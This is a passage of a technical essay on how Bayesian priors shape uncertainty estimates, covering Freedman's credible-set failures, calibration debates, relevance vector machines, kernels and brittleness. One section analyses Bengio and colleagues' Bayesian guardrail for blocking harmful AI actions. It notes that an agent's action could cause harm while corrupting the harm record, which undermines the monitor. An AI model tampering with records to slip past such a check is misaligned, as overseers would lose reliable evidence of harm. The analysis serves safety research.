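For n = 10,000, this factor is 0.99 for the 10th coefficient, 0.5 for the 100th and 0.01 for the 1,000th. With more data, the data outweigh the prior for more coefficients, but there are always infinitely many for which the prior matters more. *Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) explains the difficulty in terms of flat priors. With finitely many parameters, a continuous prior is nearly flat over a small enough region, but in infinitely many dimensions there is no flat distribution for it to approximate.

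Now take the credible set of all functions within some radius of the posterior mean, with the radius chosen so that the set holds 95% of the posterior. The squared distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences in their coefficients. Freedman analyses the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true function. For this prior, his formulas show that seven eighths of the posterior variance of that squared distance comes from noise in the data. The other eighth comes from bias, because shrinking the coefficients produces a larger error for some functions than for others.

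We can use these formulas to calculate the coverage for a given function. For 95% of the functions drawn from the prior, it lies between about 85% and 99% at any given large n. The average over the prior is still 95%, as the proof requires. But unlike the coverages in the table, the coverage for a single function does not converge as n grows. The bias shrinks to zero, but so does the posterior spread of the squared distance. Freedman proves that for almost every function drawn from the prior, and for any number k, there are sample sizes at which the bias pushes the squared distance more than k posterior standard deviations above its posterior average. When k is large, the coverage at those sample sizes is close to zero.

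Results can be much worse for functions that are untypical under the prior. Freedman shows that arbitrarily close to any function there is a rougher one for which the squared error falls only as a small power of n, such as n to the power −0.1. A million times more data would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 4 but the posterior variance by a factor of about 1,000. The posterior mean still converges to the true function, but the coverage of the credible set goes to zero.

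Freedman's "sad lesson" is that anyone who wants to know the coverage in such a problem must compute it. He extends the warning to models with a large but finite number of parameters, because the data overwhelm the prior only when the sample is large compared with the number of parameters.

Whether the theorem fails depends on the quantity we ask about. In Freedman's example, it holds for any fixed number of coefficients. It also holds for the whole squared distance if the prior variances fall exponentially, or if the distance gives less weight to high frequencies. *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (Bickel and Kleijn, 2012) gives conditions under which the theorem holds for a parameter of interest in a model that also contains an unknown function.

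Credible sets can also be modified to improve their coverage. Multiplying the radius by a large enough constant makes the set conservative, but Nickl objects that users don't know which constant to choose. He and Castillo instead change the set's shape so that it depends less on high frequencies, which gives exactly the right coverage in large samples. In simulations by Ray that Nickl reproduces, the two kinds of set look almost the same. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) claims to refute Freedman's lesson by showing that suitably enlarged credible sets serve as confidence sets in a wide range of such models. However, the enlargement has to be worked out for each model, so this result does not justify treating the 95% set that a user would normally compute as a confidence set.

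### When the estimate itself goes wrong

In some models, even the estimate fails to converge. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives examples in which the aim is to find the centre of a distribution of unknown shape. The blog post *The second coming of Cauchy* describes one of them. In this example, each observation is a location θ plus an error. The prior on θ is standard normal, and the prior on the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions that is built around a chosen base distribution. The base here is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

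Suppose that θ is 0 and the errors fall in two tight clusters of equal probability, around −10 and 10. A Dirichlet process treats every value not seen before as a fresh draw from the base, so if all the observations are distinct, the posterior for θ is the same as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. The Cauchy likelihood here peaks near −9.95 and 9.95. One extra observation in the right-hand cluster makes the right-hand peak about 400 times more probable than the other. The posterior therefore concentrates near one of two wrong answers and switches between them as the cluster with more observations changes.

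Adding a hypothesis can also stop the posterior from converging to the truth. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows this for samples from an unknown distribution on the integers. It starts with a class of priors for which the posterior always converges to the true distribution. If the modeller also gives some prior probability to one specific distribution, the posterior may no longer converge.

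These results do not contradict the guarantee, since cases with a prior probability of zero have no effect on an average over the prior. They matter to anyone who doubts that the truth was drawn from the prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) shows how much can depend on details of the prior that no one would think to specify. It considers an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and priors that agree on any finite number of its moments (the mean, the mean square and so on). Given precise enough data, the posterior estimates of the mean under these priors range from almost 0 to almost 1. One objection is that the extreme priors are tailored to the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all such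 analysis. Their result is a reason to distrust a prior specified only by a list of summaries, but it doesn't show that the priors people use behave this way.

### The forecaster who expects to be calibrated

The guarantee has a counterpart for a single long sequence of forecasts. Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is coherent, which means that all the forecasts come from one joint probability distribution, updated on the weather so far. Suppose we select days by a rule that uses only information available before each day's weather, such as choosing every day with a forecast near 30%. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will match the average forecast in the long run.

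The proof resembles the argument that the average gain from a long series of fair bets tends to zero. Given the past, the forecaster expects the difference between each outcome and its forecast to be zero on average. The average of these differences therefore tends to zero as the number of forecasts grows, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

Every forecasting method is badly miscalibrated on some sequence of weather, such as one where it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The theorem implies only that a coherent forecaster gives such a sequence a probability of zero.

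Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days and it rains on 500 of them, anyone else would conclude that something is wrong with the forecasts. The forecaster can reach the same conclusion by updating on the data only if the prior gave some alternative a nonzero probability.

The philosopher Gordon Belot based a general objection to Bayesianism on this kind of certainty in his 2013 paper *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He mainly targeted a closely related theorem, under which Bayesians are certain that their opinions will converge to the truth. Belot showed that, for a forecaster who remains open to changing their mind, the sequences on which convergence fails can be typical in a topological sense, even though the forecaster must give them a total probability of zero. He concluded that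 Bayesian theory makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, because under it a rational person may not doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

Freedman's paper contains an example of the same conflict. With prior variances of 1/i², the mean squared error falls as 1/√n for almost every function drawn from the prior. But for topologically typical functions, however slow a rate of convergence we choose, the error exceeds it at some sample sizes.

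Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability of their union. Bayesians who do not accept that rule may doubt that they will converge. Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that the worry largely disappears if we read the theorems as claims about a large but finite number of observations. Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues objected in 2018 to Belot's standard of modesty. They showed that using topological typicality as a guide would itself require extreme prior opinions, for example about how observed frequencies behave in the long run.

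The last reply is a good reason not to treat topologically typical sequences as likely. But none of the replies gives a forecaster a way to detect an error that the prior ruled out, which is the practical difficulty with a predictive variance. The probability a model assigns to its own calibration follows from its assumptions, so it is not evidence for them.

### Bounding the probability of harm

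One proposal for AI safety relies directly on these guarantees. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the action is too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown because the correct theory of the world is unknown. But a Bayesian can calculate the probability of harm under each theory and the posterior probability of each theory.

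Averaging over the theories is not safe enough for this purpose. Suppose that three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm. The average weighted by these probabilities is about 0.9%, but if the third theory is true, the action is very dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

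For independent observations from a fixed distribution, they choose the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. If τ* is the true theory, x the action and its context, and D the data, then with enough data

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

The result does not specify how much data is enough.

An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so in practice they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep each theory that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the resulting set S. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

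$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S}\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, which does not increase on average if the data come from that theory. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. That is more than α, so the true theory stays in S, and the maximum probability of harm over S is at least the true probability.

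The bound is useful only if the truth has a substantial prior probability. If that probability is 1% and we accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005. S then includes the third theory in the example, and the bound is 60%. Setting α to 0.05 would exclude that theory and lower the bound to 2%, but the truth would then need a prior probability above one quarter even if we accepted a 20% chance of failure.

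Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions whose average rewards depended on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. The prior gave equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little, whereas an α close to one blocked few actions and the agent died often. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led to underestimates of that chance. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one based on the ordinary posterior average. In this test, the more complicated method therefore had no clear advantage unless the user was willing to give up most of the reward.

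Both bounds assume that the true theory is on a countable list and has a positive prior probability. In the game, this is true by construction. In the real world, the list would have to include a complete and correct description of everything relevant, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do without one. If the true theory is not on the list and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to it in KL divergence. Those theories may predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm.

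Even a list that includes the true theory can contain a false one that the data cannot rule out. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions about the data, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Their predictions differ for an action that causes harm and also corrupts the record. With a small enough α, both theories stay in S while the records remain accurate, so the guardrail can still block such an action if the true theory gives it a high probability of harm.

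## How the prior sets the variance away from the data

The prior determines how wide the predictive interval is where there are no data, though a modest error in the prior usually does little harm where data are plentiful. In the Gaussian process formula given earlier, the variance of a new outcome at input x is the noise variance σ² plus the function's prior variance k(x, x), minus a reduction due to the observations. For most common kernels, this reduction shrinks to zero as x moves away from the observed inputs, leaving only the noise variance and the prior variance. More observations far from x do not change this. The interval at x is therefore wide if the prior variance there is large, and as narrow as the noise allows if the prior variance is zero, even though no outcome has been observed at x.

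### The relevance vector machine

The clearest example of a prior with this fault is the relevance vector machine, which Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, introduced as a Bayesian alternative to the support vector machine, a popular method whose predictions came without probabilities. Its function is a weighted sum of basis functions:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x), \qquad \phi_j(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x_j)^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)$$

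Each basis function is usually a bump of width λ centred on a training input. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and its own variance 1/αⱼ. Training sets the αⱼ and the noise variance by empirical Bayes, which the next section covers. Most of the αⱼ go to infinity, which forces their weights to zero and removes their bumps. The training inputs whose bumps remain are the relevance vectors. There are usually few of them, so predictions take little compute.

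Let φ(x) be the vector of basis function values at x, Φ the matrix of these values at all the training inputs, and A the diagonal matrix of the αⱼ. The predictive variance is

$$v(x) = \sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\sigma^{-2}\Phi^\top\Phi + A\right)^{-1}$$

where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, analysed what happens to this formula away from the data. Every bump falls to zero far from its centre, so φ(x) goes to zero and the variance falls to σ². The epistemic part is therefore largest near the relevance vectors and disappears far from them, which is the opposite of what a user would want.

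The prior causes the problem. A sum of bumps is flat wherever there are no bumps, so the prior gives no probability to functions that vary there. Because the bumps are centered on the training inputs, the function must be flat wherever nobody collected data.

The predictive variance can be worked out by hand for a model with one bump of width 1 centred at 0, a weight with prior variance 1, a noise variance of 0.1, and a single observation at input 0. The posterior variance of the weight is 1/(10 + 1) = 0.091, so the predictive variance at x is 0.1 + 0.091 exp(−x²). The table compares this predictive variance with that of a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and that of a repaired version of the relevance vector machine.

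| Distance from the observation | Relevance vector machine | Repaired version | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The three models have nearly the same variance at the observation, but at a distance of 3 the Gaussian process's variance is 11 times the relevance vector machine's. Tipping derives the same limit in an appendix to his paper, notes that it may seem odd, and advises care in interpreting the error bars.

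### The repair and its cost

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela repair the model by adding one more bump whenever they make a prediction, centred on the test input x∗ itself. Its weight has prior variance 1/α∗. The predictive variance becomes

$$v_*(x_*) = v(x_*) + \frac{e_*^2}{\alpha_* + s_*}$$

Here e∗ measures how badly the existing bumps reproduce the new one at x∗, and s∗ is the precision that the training data add to the new weight. The extra term can't be negative, so the repair never lowers the variance. Far from the data, e∗ approaches 1 and s∗ approaches 0, so the extra term approaches 1/α∗, which is the prior variance of the function at that point.

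The modeller has to choose α∗. Empirical Bayes, which tunes the other αⱼ, would usually set α∗ to infinity for a test input far from the training data, because a bump there does not help explain those data. This would remove the new bump and bring back the narrow intervals. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela instead set 1/α∗ to the variance of the observed outcomes, assuming that the function may vary everywhere about as much as it does in the data.

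The repair gives up the advantage of sparsity. With M relevance vectors, the original model needs about M² operations to compute a variance, and it can discard the rest of the training set. The repaired model must keep all N training outcomes, because the posterior for the new weight depends on them, and it needs about MN operations. For 27 relevance vectors and 455 training cases, this is about 12,000 operations instead of 700. Refitting on the relevance vectors alone would take less computation, but it makes the variance too large, because the discarded cases may include some close to the test input. The paper presents the repair to show what is wrong with the original model and doesn't recommend it for practical use.

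The two models and a full Gaussian process were compared by ten-fold cross-validation on Boston house prices (13 inputs) and on a simulated robot arm (8 inputs and 2,000 training cases). Negative log test density is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a model gave to the actual outcome. It penalises poor point predictions and intervals that are too narrow or too wide, and lower is better.

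| | Relevance vector machine | Repaired version | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, squared error | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
| Boston housing, negative log density | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm, squared error | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| Robot arm, negative log density | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

On the housing data, the repaired model's squared error does not differ significantly from the original's, but its log density is significantly higher, mainly because its variances are better. It places about 6% more density on a typical outcome. On the robot arm data, the gain is about 12%, and the squared error also improves significantly. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela take this as a sign that the original model had removed too many bumps to fit the data well.

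The full Gaussian process beats both by a wider margin, but some of its advantage in log density comes from more accurate point predictions, so the figures don't isolate the quality of its variances. The test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases, so neither experiment measures how the models perform far from the data, where their variances differ most.

### Too few functions

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried wider basis functions of the form log(1 + ‖x − xⱼ‖²), which grow without limit away from their centres. The variance still failed to grow properly away from the data.

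The deeper cause is that a model with M basis functions contains only M linearly independent functions. If we draw a random function from the prior and reveal its values one at a time, the first M values can be almost anything, but together they fix the weights and therefore the value at every other input. A straight line through the origin is the extreme case, since one exact value away from the origin determines the whole line. A Gaussian process with this property is called degenerate. With enough data, its epistemic variance becomes small even in regions without observations, because the data determine all M weights almost exactly.

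In classification, the same fault is less visible because the predictions look suitably cautious. If the function goes to zero far from the data, the predicted probability of each of two classes goes to one half. The model assigns no uncertainty to that value, just as the forecaster Anna is sure that the chance of rain is 50%, so all of the entropy counts as aleatoric.

Adding bumps everywhere removes the degeneracy. If the centres fill the whole line and the weight variances shrink in proportion to the spacing, the sum of bumps becomes a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, proportional to exp(−(x − x′)²/4λ²). This kernel is probably the most common choice in practice. The repaired model approximates such a process by adding a bump only where a prediction is needed.

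### The same fault in sparse Gaussian processes

Exact Gaussian process inference takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of observations, which in 2005 limited it to a few thousand observations. Many approximations therefore summarise the function by its values at a small set of "inducing" inputs. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen showed that most of these methods are equivalent to exact inference with an altered prior, which makes their effect on the variance easy to see.

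In the method known as the subset of regressors, the function's value at any input is a fixed linear combination of its values at the inducing inputs. Its prior variance at x is therefore only

$$Q(x,x) = k_u(x)^\top K_{uu}^{-1} k_u(x)$$

where k_u(x) holds the kernel values between x and the inducing inputs, and K_uu those among the inducing inputs. Q(x, x) is the part of the true prior variance that the inducing values explain. Far from all of them it is zero. With a single inducing input at 0 and a squared exponential kernel, the method reproduces the relevance vector machine's column in the first table exactly.

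The deterministic training conditional adds the missing variance, k(x, x) − Q(x, x), back at the test input. Its mean predictions are identical, its variance is never smaller, and it requires the same order of computation. In the small example it reproduces the Gaussian process column. However, the method is slightly incoherent because the covariance between two function values depends on whether their inputs belong to the training set or the test set, so no single prior over functions corresponds to it. The Nyström approximation has a worse problem, because it mixes exact and approximate covariances in a way that can produce negative predictive variances.

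A finite number of basis functions does less harm when the number is large. Evans and Nair (2020), in *Quadruply Stochastic Gaussian Processes*, approximated the squared exponential kernel with 100,000 wave-like basis functions and compared it with a sparse Gaussian process that had 512 inducing inputs. On one data set of 63,608 cases, both had a root mean squared error of 0.120, but the average negative log density on one split of the data was −0.27 for the large basis and 36.1 for the sparse process. Evans and Nair attribute the sparse process's poor density to overconfident predictions. A degenerate prior is unlikely to be the cause, because this type of sparse process retains the full prior variance far from its inducing inputs. The sparse process also had the better density on three of their six data sets.

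### Kernels between and beyond the data

Even when a model has the right prior variance, its predictive variance can rise to that level too slowly or too quickly away from the data. Suppose we observe a function without noise at inputs 1 and 3. The next table gives the function's remaining variance between the observations (at input 2) and beyond them. The first three kernels have a prior variance of 1 everywhere.

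| Prior on the function | At 2 | At 4 | At 6 | At 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, exp(−d²/2) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, exp(−d) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Periodic, repeating every 10 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Brownian motion starting from 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here d is the distance between two inputs. Functions under the squared exponential kernel are very smooth, so the observed values on either side of a gap restrict the values in between. Functions under the exponential kernel are jagged, and their variance at input 2 is more than twice as large. The periodic kernel gives nearly the same variances as the squared exponential near the data, but its variance is zero at input 13 because that input is exactly one period from the observation at 3. Brownian motion drifts without limit, so its variance keeps growing.

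The variance at input 13 could thus be 0, 1 or 10. Even thousands of observations between 1 and 3 would not show whether the function repeats after 10 units. A modeller who chooses the periodic kernel needs another reason to believe in the period, such as knowing that the input is the time of year.

The variance also depends on the length scale, the distance over which correlations fade. Doubling the length scale in the squared exponential kernel reduces the variance at input 2 from 0.35 to 0.03 and at input 4 from 0.63 to 0.15. Users normally tune the length scale on the data.

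Even when the predictive variance returns to the prior variance, it still limits which function values are plausible. Far from the data, a squared exponential process with prior mean 0 and variance 1 puts the function between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability. If the true function is f(x) = x, its value at input 13 is 13 prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The interval there is much wider than the relevance vector machine's, but it still excludes the true value.

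### What a prior on weights means for functions

Modellers often put a prior on weights instead of choosing a kernel. When a model is linear in its weights, Evans and Nair note that the two descriptions are equivalent. Weights with a normal prior of mean 0 and covariance C give a Gaussian process with kernel

$$k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top C\,\phi(x')$$

We can't tell what a prior on a weight implies for predictions without knowing what the weight multiplies. A standard normal prior on the weight of a bump makes the function certain to be zero far from the bump, while the same prior on the slope of a line gives the function a variance of x².

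In a neural network, the basis functions themselves have unknown weights. Consider a network with one input and H hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,h(a_j x + b_j)$$

Every aⱼ and bⱼ has a standard normal prior, and every vⱼ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/H. The variance of vⱼ must shrink with H because the contributions of the units add up. If each vⱼ had variance 1, a network with 1,000 units would have a prior variance 1,000 times as large. When H is large, the function's values at any set of inputs are sums of many small independent terms, so they are approximately jointly normal. A very wide network is therefore close to a Gaussian process, with a kernel that depends on h.

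Suppose first that h is a step from −1 to 1. The prior variance of the function is 1 at every input, just as for a squared exponential kernel. But each unit switches only once, usually near zero, and past the last switch the function is constant. Its values at distant inputs on the same side are therefore strongly correlated. The correlation between the values at x and x′ is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\big|\arctan x - \arctan x'\big|$$

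For x = 10, the correlation never falls below 0.94, however large x′ becomes. A single exact observation at 10 reduces the variance at an input of one million from 1 to 0.12. This network's variance does not return to its prior value as x′ increases, because the correlations given by its kernel do not decay to zero.

Many modern networks use rectified linear units instead, for which h(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function is a straight line past the last switch. If we double the variance of the vⱼ to 2/H, the prior variance of the function is 1 + x². One exact observation at 10 leaves a variance of about 79 at input 100, which is much larger than with the step units but less than 1% of the prior variance there.

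Both networks have independent normal priors on all their weights. These priors encode definite and different assumptions about what happens beyond the data, though many people would call them uninformative. These results apply to exact inference in very wide networks; a later section covers how real networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Ranges of answers over sets of priors

If several priors seem reasonable, an analyst can compute the posterior under each of them and see how much the answer varies. Robust Bayesian analysis makes this systematic. It takes a set of priors Π and a quantity of interest Q, and reports the smallest and largest posterior expectations:

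$$L = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q \mid y], \qquad U = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q \mid y]$$

Suppose the operator measuring the rod of unknown length will accept any prior standard deviation between 0.5 and 2 mm. After one reading of 102 mm, the estimated length ranges from 100.4 to 101.6 mm, depending on the prior standard deviation. After 100 readings that average 102 mm, it ranges only from 101.9 to 102.0 mm.

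The same analysis gives a very different result for a function far from the data. If the prior variance of a Gaussian process can be anywhere from 0.25 to 4, so can the epistemic variance at a distant input, and more observations elsewhere do not narrow that range.

Small errors in the prior are also harmless in many discrete problems. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91. If the analyst has miscounted the coins by two and the "fair" ones really land heads 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93.

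### Brittleness

With continuous outcomes, the range can be as wide as possible. The earlier example concerned priors that agree on finitely many moments. Another version of the theorem concerns models that are close in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013) states that however small a distance we allow, and however much data we have, every parametric Bayesian model has another within that distance that leads to the opposite conclusion.

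Owhadi and colleagues show how this happens with one observation, at 0.5, from an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. In model A, the distribution shifts from near 0 to near 1 as a parameter θ, which has a flat prior, increases. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the distribution's mean is one half. Model B is the same except that, for every θ below 0.999, the density is a billion times lower in a narrow gap around 0.5. An observation at 0.5 is then almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, so the posterior concentrates on those values and the estimated mean is close to 1. Putting the gap at large values of θ instead would move the estimate close to 0.

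The two models get closer in total variation as the gap narrows. But Bayes' rule uses the density at the observed data, where the two models' densities differ by a factor of a billion. Measuring closeness by KL divergence would not exclude model B either, because its divergence from model A also shrinks to zero as the gap narrows.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny that it matters in practice. Their example uses beta distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean θ and a flat prior on θ, and four observations at 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The posterior mean of θ is 0.26, close to the value of 0.30 that generated the data. Cutting gaps at the four observed points in every distribution with θ below 0.99 pushes the posterior mean above 0.99, even though θ = 0.99 gives a probability of only about 10⁻³⁸ to four observations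 at or below 0.40. Nobody could know where to put these gaps before seeing the data, and they would be implausible even afterwards. They are also not what worries a statistician who doubts the exact shape of a distribution.

Owhadi and colleagues also reply that any rule against priors that depend on the data "too much" would be circular. They try to exclude the gaps directly by requiring every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. The quantity of interest is the probability of an outcome above 0.75, and the prior information limits its expected value to at most 0.5. If α is 1, all distributions give the data the same probability, so the upper bound stays at 0.5 and we learn nothing from the data. With the data, the upper bound rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to 0.99 if α is 10.

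The worst prior puts half its probability on distributions where the answer is 1 and half on distributions where it is 0. The probabilities that the two groups give to the data can differ by a factor of α², so the posterior odds can reach α² to 1. If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, these factors multiply, and a tolerance of 10% allows odds of about 14,000 to 1 after 50 observations. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since a model can learn only if its distributions give the data different probabilities. But the worst prior still pairs the extreme answer with whichever distributions happen to give the observed data higher probability, so Wallstrom and Higdon's objection applies here too.

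Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, argues that real measurements have finite precision, so continuous distributions are only approximations, and a paradox that disappears in the finite case is a fault of the approximation. Suppose that instruments record outcomes to two decimals and each value has a probability of about 1%. Making one recorded value impossible then requires changing the model by at least about 0.01 in total variation. The theorem therefore applies only when measurements are precise enough that the probability of each recorded value is small compared with the permitted change to the model. Evans also points out that a large enough set of priors trivially produces the widest possible range, so the result matters little without a reason to consider that particular set.

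The disagreement remains unresolved. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, listed the brittleness results among several challenges to Bayesian inference that he considered unanswered. But the companion paper that Evans reviewed, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), concedes that the problem does not seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method and applies more generally.

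The critics have the better argument about ordinary data analysis, because no one holds the damaging priors. But the theorem does show that a model can be close to the truth in total variation without having a posterior close to the right one. Someone certifying a safety-critical system would therefore need more evidence than closeness in total variation.

The prior matters for a predictive variance far from the data even without such a contrivance. The kernels in the second table are all commonly used, and their variances at input 13 range from 0 to 10. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) recalls that Bayesian answers are robust when the set of priors has finitely many dimensions, as it does when an analyst varies a few hyperparameters. The rod behaves this way, but a variance at a remote input can stay sensitive even to a single hyperparameter. An analyst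 can check for this sensitivity by recomputing the variance at the input of interest under each kernel and prior variance that seems plausible.

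## Tuning the prior on the same data

Analysts rarely know in advance how quickly a function varies, so they usually estimate the length scale from the data. The most common method is empirical Bayes, which chooses the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. The marginal likelihood is the denominator of Bayes' rule. It cancels out when the hyperparameters are fixed, but it changes with the length scale.

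### How the marginal likelihood selects a length scale

Under a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, the n observed outcomes y are jointly normal with covariance matrix C = K + σ²I. For length scale ℓ, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore

$$\log p(y \mid \ell) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log\det C - \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi$$

The first term is very negative when the outcomes fit the kernel badly, for example when neighbouring outcomes differ a lot under a long length scale. The second term penalises flexible priors. A prior with a short length scale is compatible with almost any set of outcomes, so it can't give a high probability to any particular set.

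Suppose we observe a value of 1 at input 0 and 0.8 at input 1, with noise variance 0.1. The kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between inputs, and we want the function's value at input 3.

| Length scale | Marginal likelihood | Posterior mean at input 3 | Epistemic variance at input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
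| 5 | 0.199 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 0.214 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The two outcomes are similar, so the marginal likelihood is highest for an infinite length scale, which makes the function constant. (If the second outcome had been −0.8, the marginal likelihood would have been about 600 times higher for a length scale of 0.5 than for an infinite one.) Empirical Bayes then predicts as if the function were known to be constant. Its 95% interval for the function is 0.43 to 1.28 at both input 3 and input 300. Yet the marginal likelihood is only twice as high for an infinite length scale as for a length scale of 1.

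The alternative is to put a prior on the length scale and average over its posterior, an approach known as hierarchical Bayes:

$$p(f \mid y) = \int p(f \mid y, \ell)\,p(\ell \mid y)\,d\ell, \qquad p(\ell \mid y) \propto p(\ell)\,p(y \mid \ell)$$

If we give the five length scales in the table equal prior probability, their posterior probabilities range from 10% for the shortest to 29% for the infinite one. By the law of total variance, the epistemic variance at input 3 is then 0.54, of which 0.11 comes from differences between the five posterior means. Using only the best length scale gave a variance of 0.05.

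With more data, the marginal likelihood usually has a sharper peak, and empirical Bayes and full Bayes give more similar answers. Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015) explain in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior* that some people therefore regard empirical Bayes as a version of the full Bayesian analysis that takes less computation. Plugging in estimates can understate uncertainty. Welch argues in *Bayesian uncertainty quantification of a Gaussian process* that a full Bayesian treatment sometimes can't restore the missing uncertainty, though many statisticians think that in principle it can.

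### Credible sets that miss the function

The squared exponential kernel shows how badly tuning can go wrong even with unlimited data. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study it in the setting of Freedman's example, where a function is a sum of waves of increasing frequency and we observe each coefficient with noise variance 1/n. To approximate the squared exponential kernel, they give the i-th coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance

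$$\frac{1}{a}\,e^{-i/a}$$

A larger *a* means a shorter length scale and rougher functions. Hadji and Szabó choose *a* by maximising the marginal likelihood, then take the ball around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

Their main theorem concerns functions they call self-similar, whose squared coefficients fall steadily as a power of the frequency. For some smoothness β > 0 and constants 0 < m ≤ M, every coefficient fᵢ satisfies

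$$m \le i^{1+2\beta} f_i^2 \le M$$

Hadji and Szabó consider these functions representative because estimating them is as hard as estimating functions that need to satisfy only the upper limit. According to the theorem, the coverage of the credible ball tends to zero for all of them as n grows, even if the user multiplies the radius by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

In the published version, under the same title, Hadji and Szabó (2021) prove the same result when the hyperparameter a has a prior, under mild conditions that common choices such as a gamma prior satisfy. Ignoring uncertainty about the hyperparameter is therefore not the main problem here.

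### Why tuning smooths too much

For a given a, the posterior mean of a coefficient is its observed value multiplied by

$$\frac{n}{n + a\,e^{i/a}}$$

This factor is close to 1 for low frequencies and drops to one half at i = a log(n/a). Well beyond that point, the model treats the coefficients as zero and gives them almost no variance.

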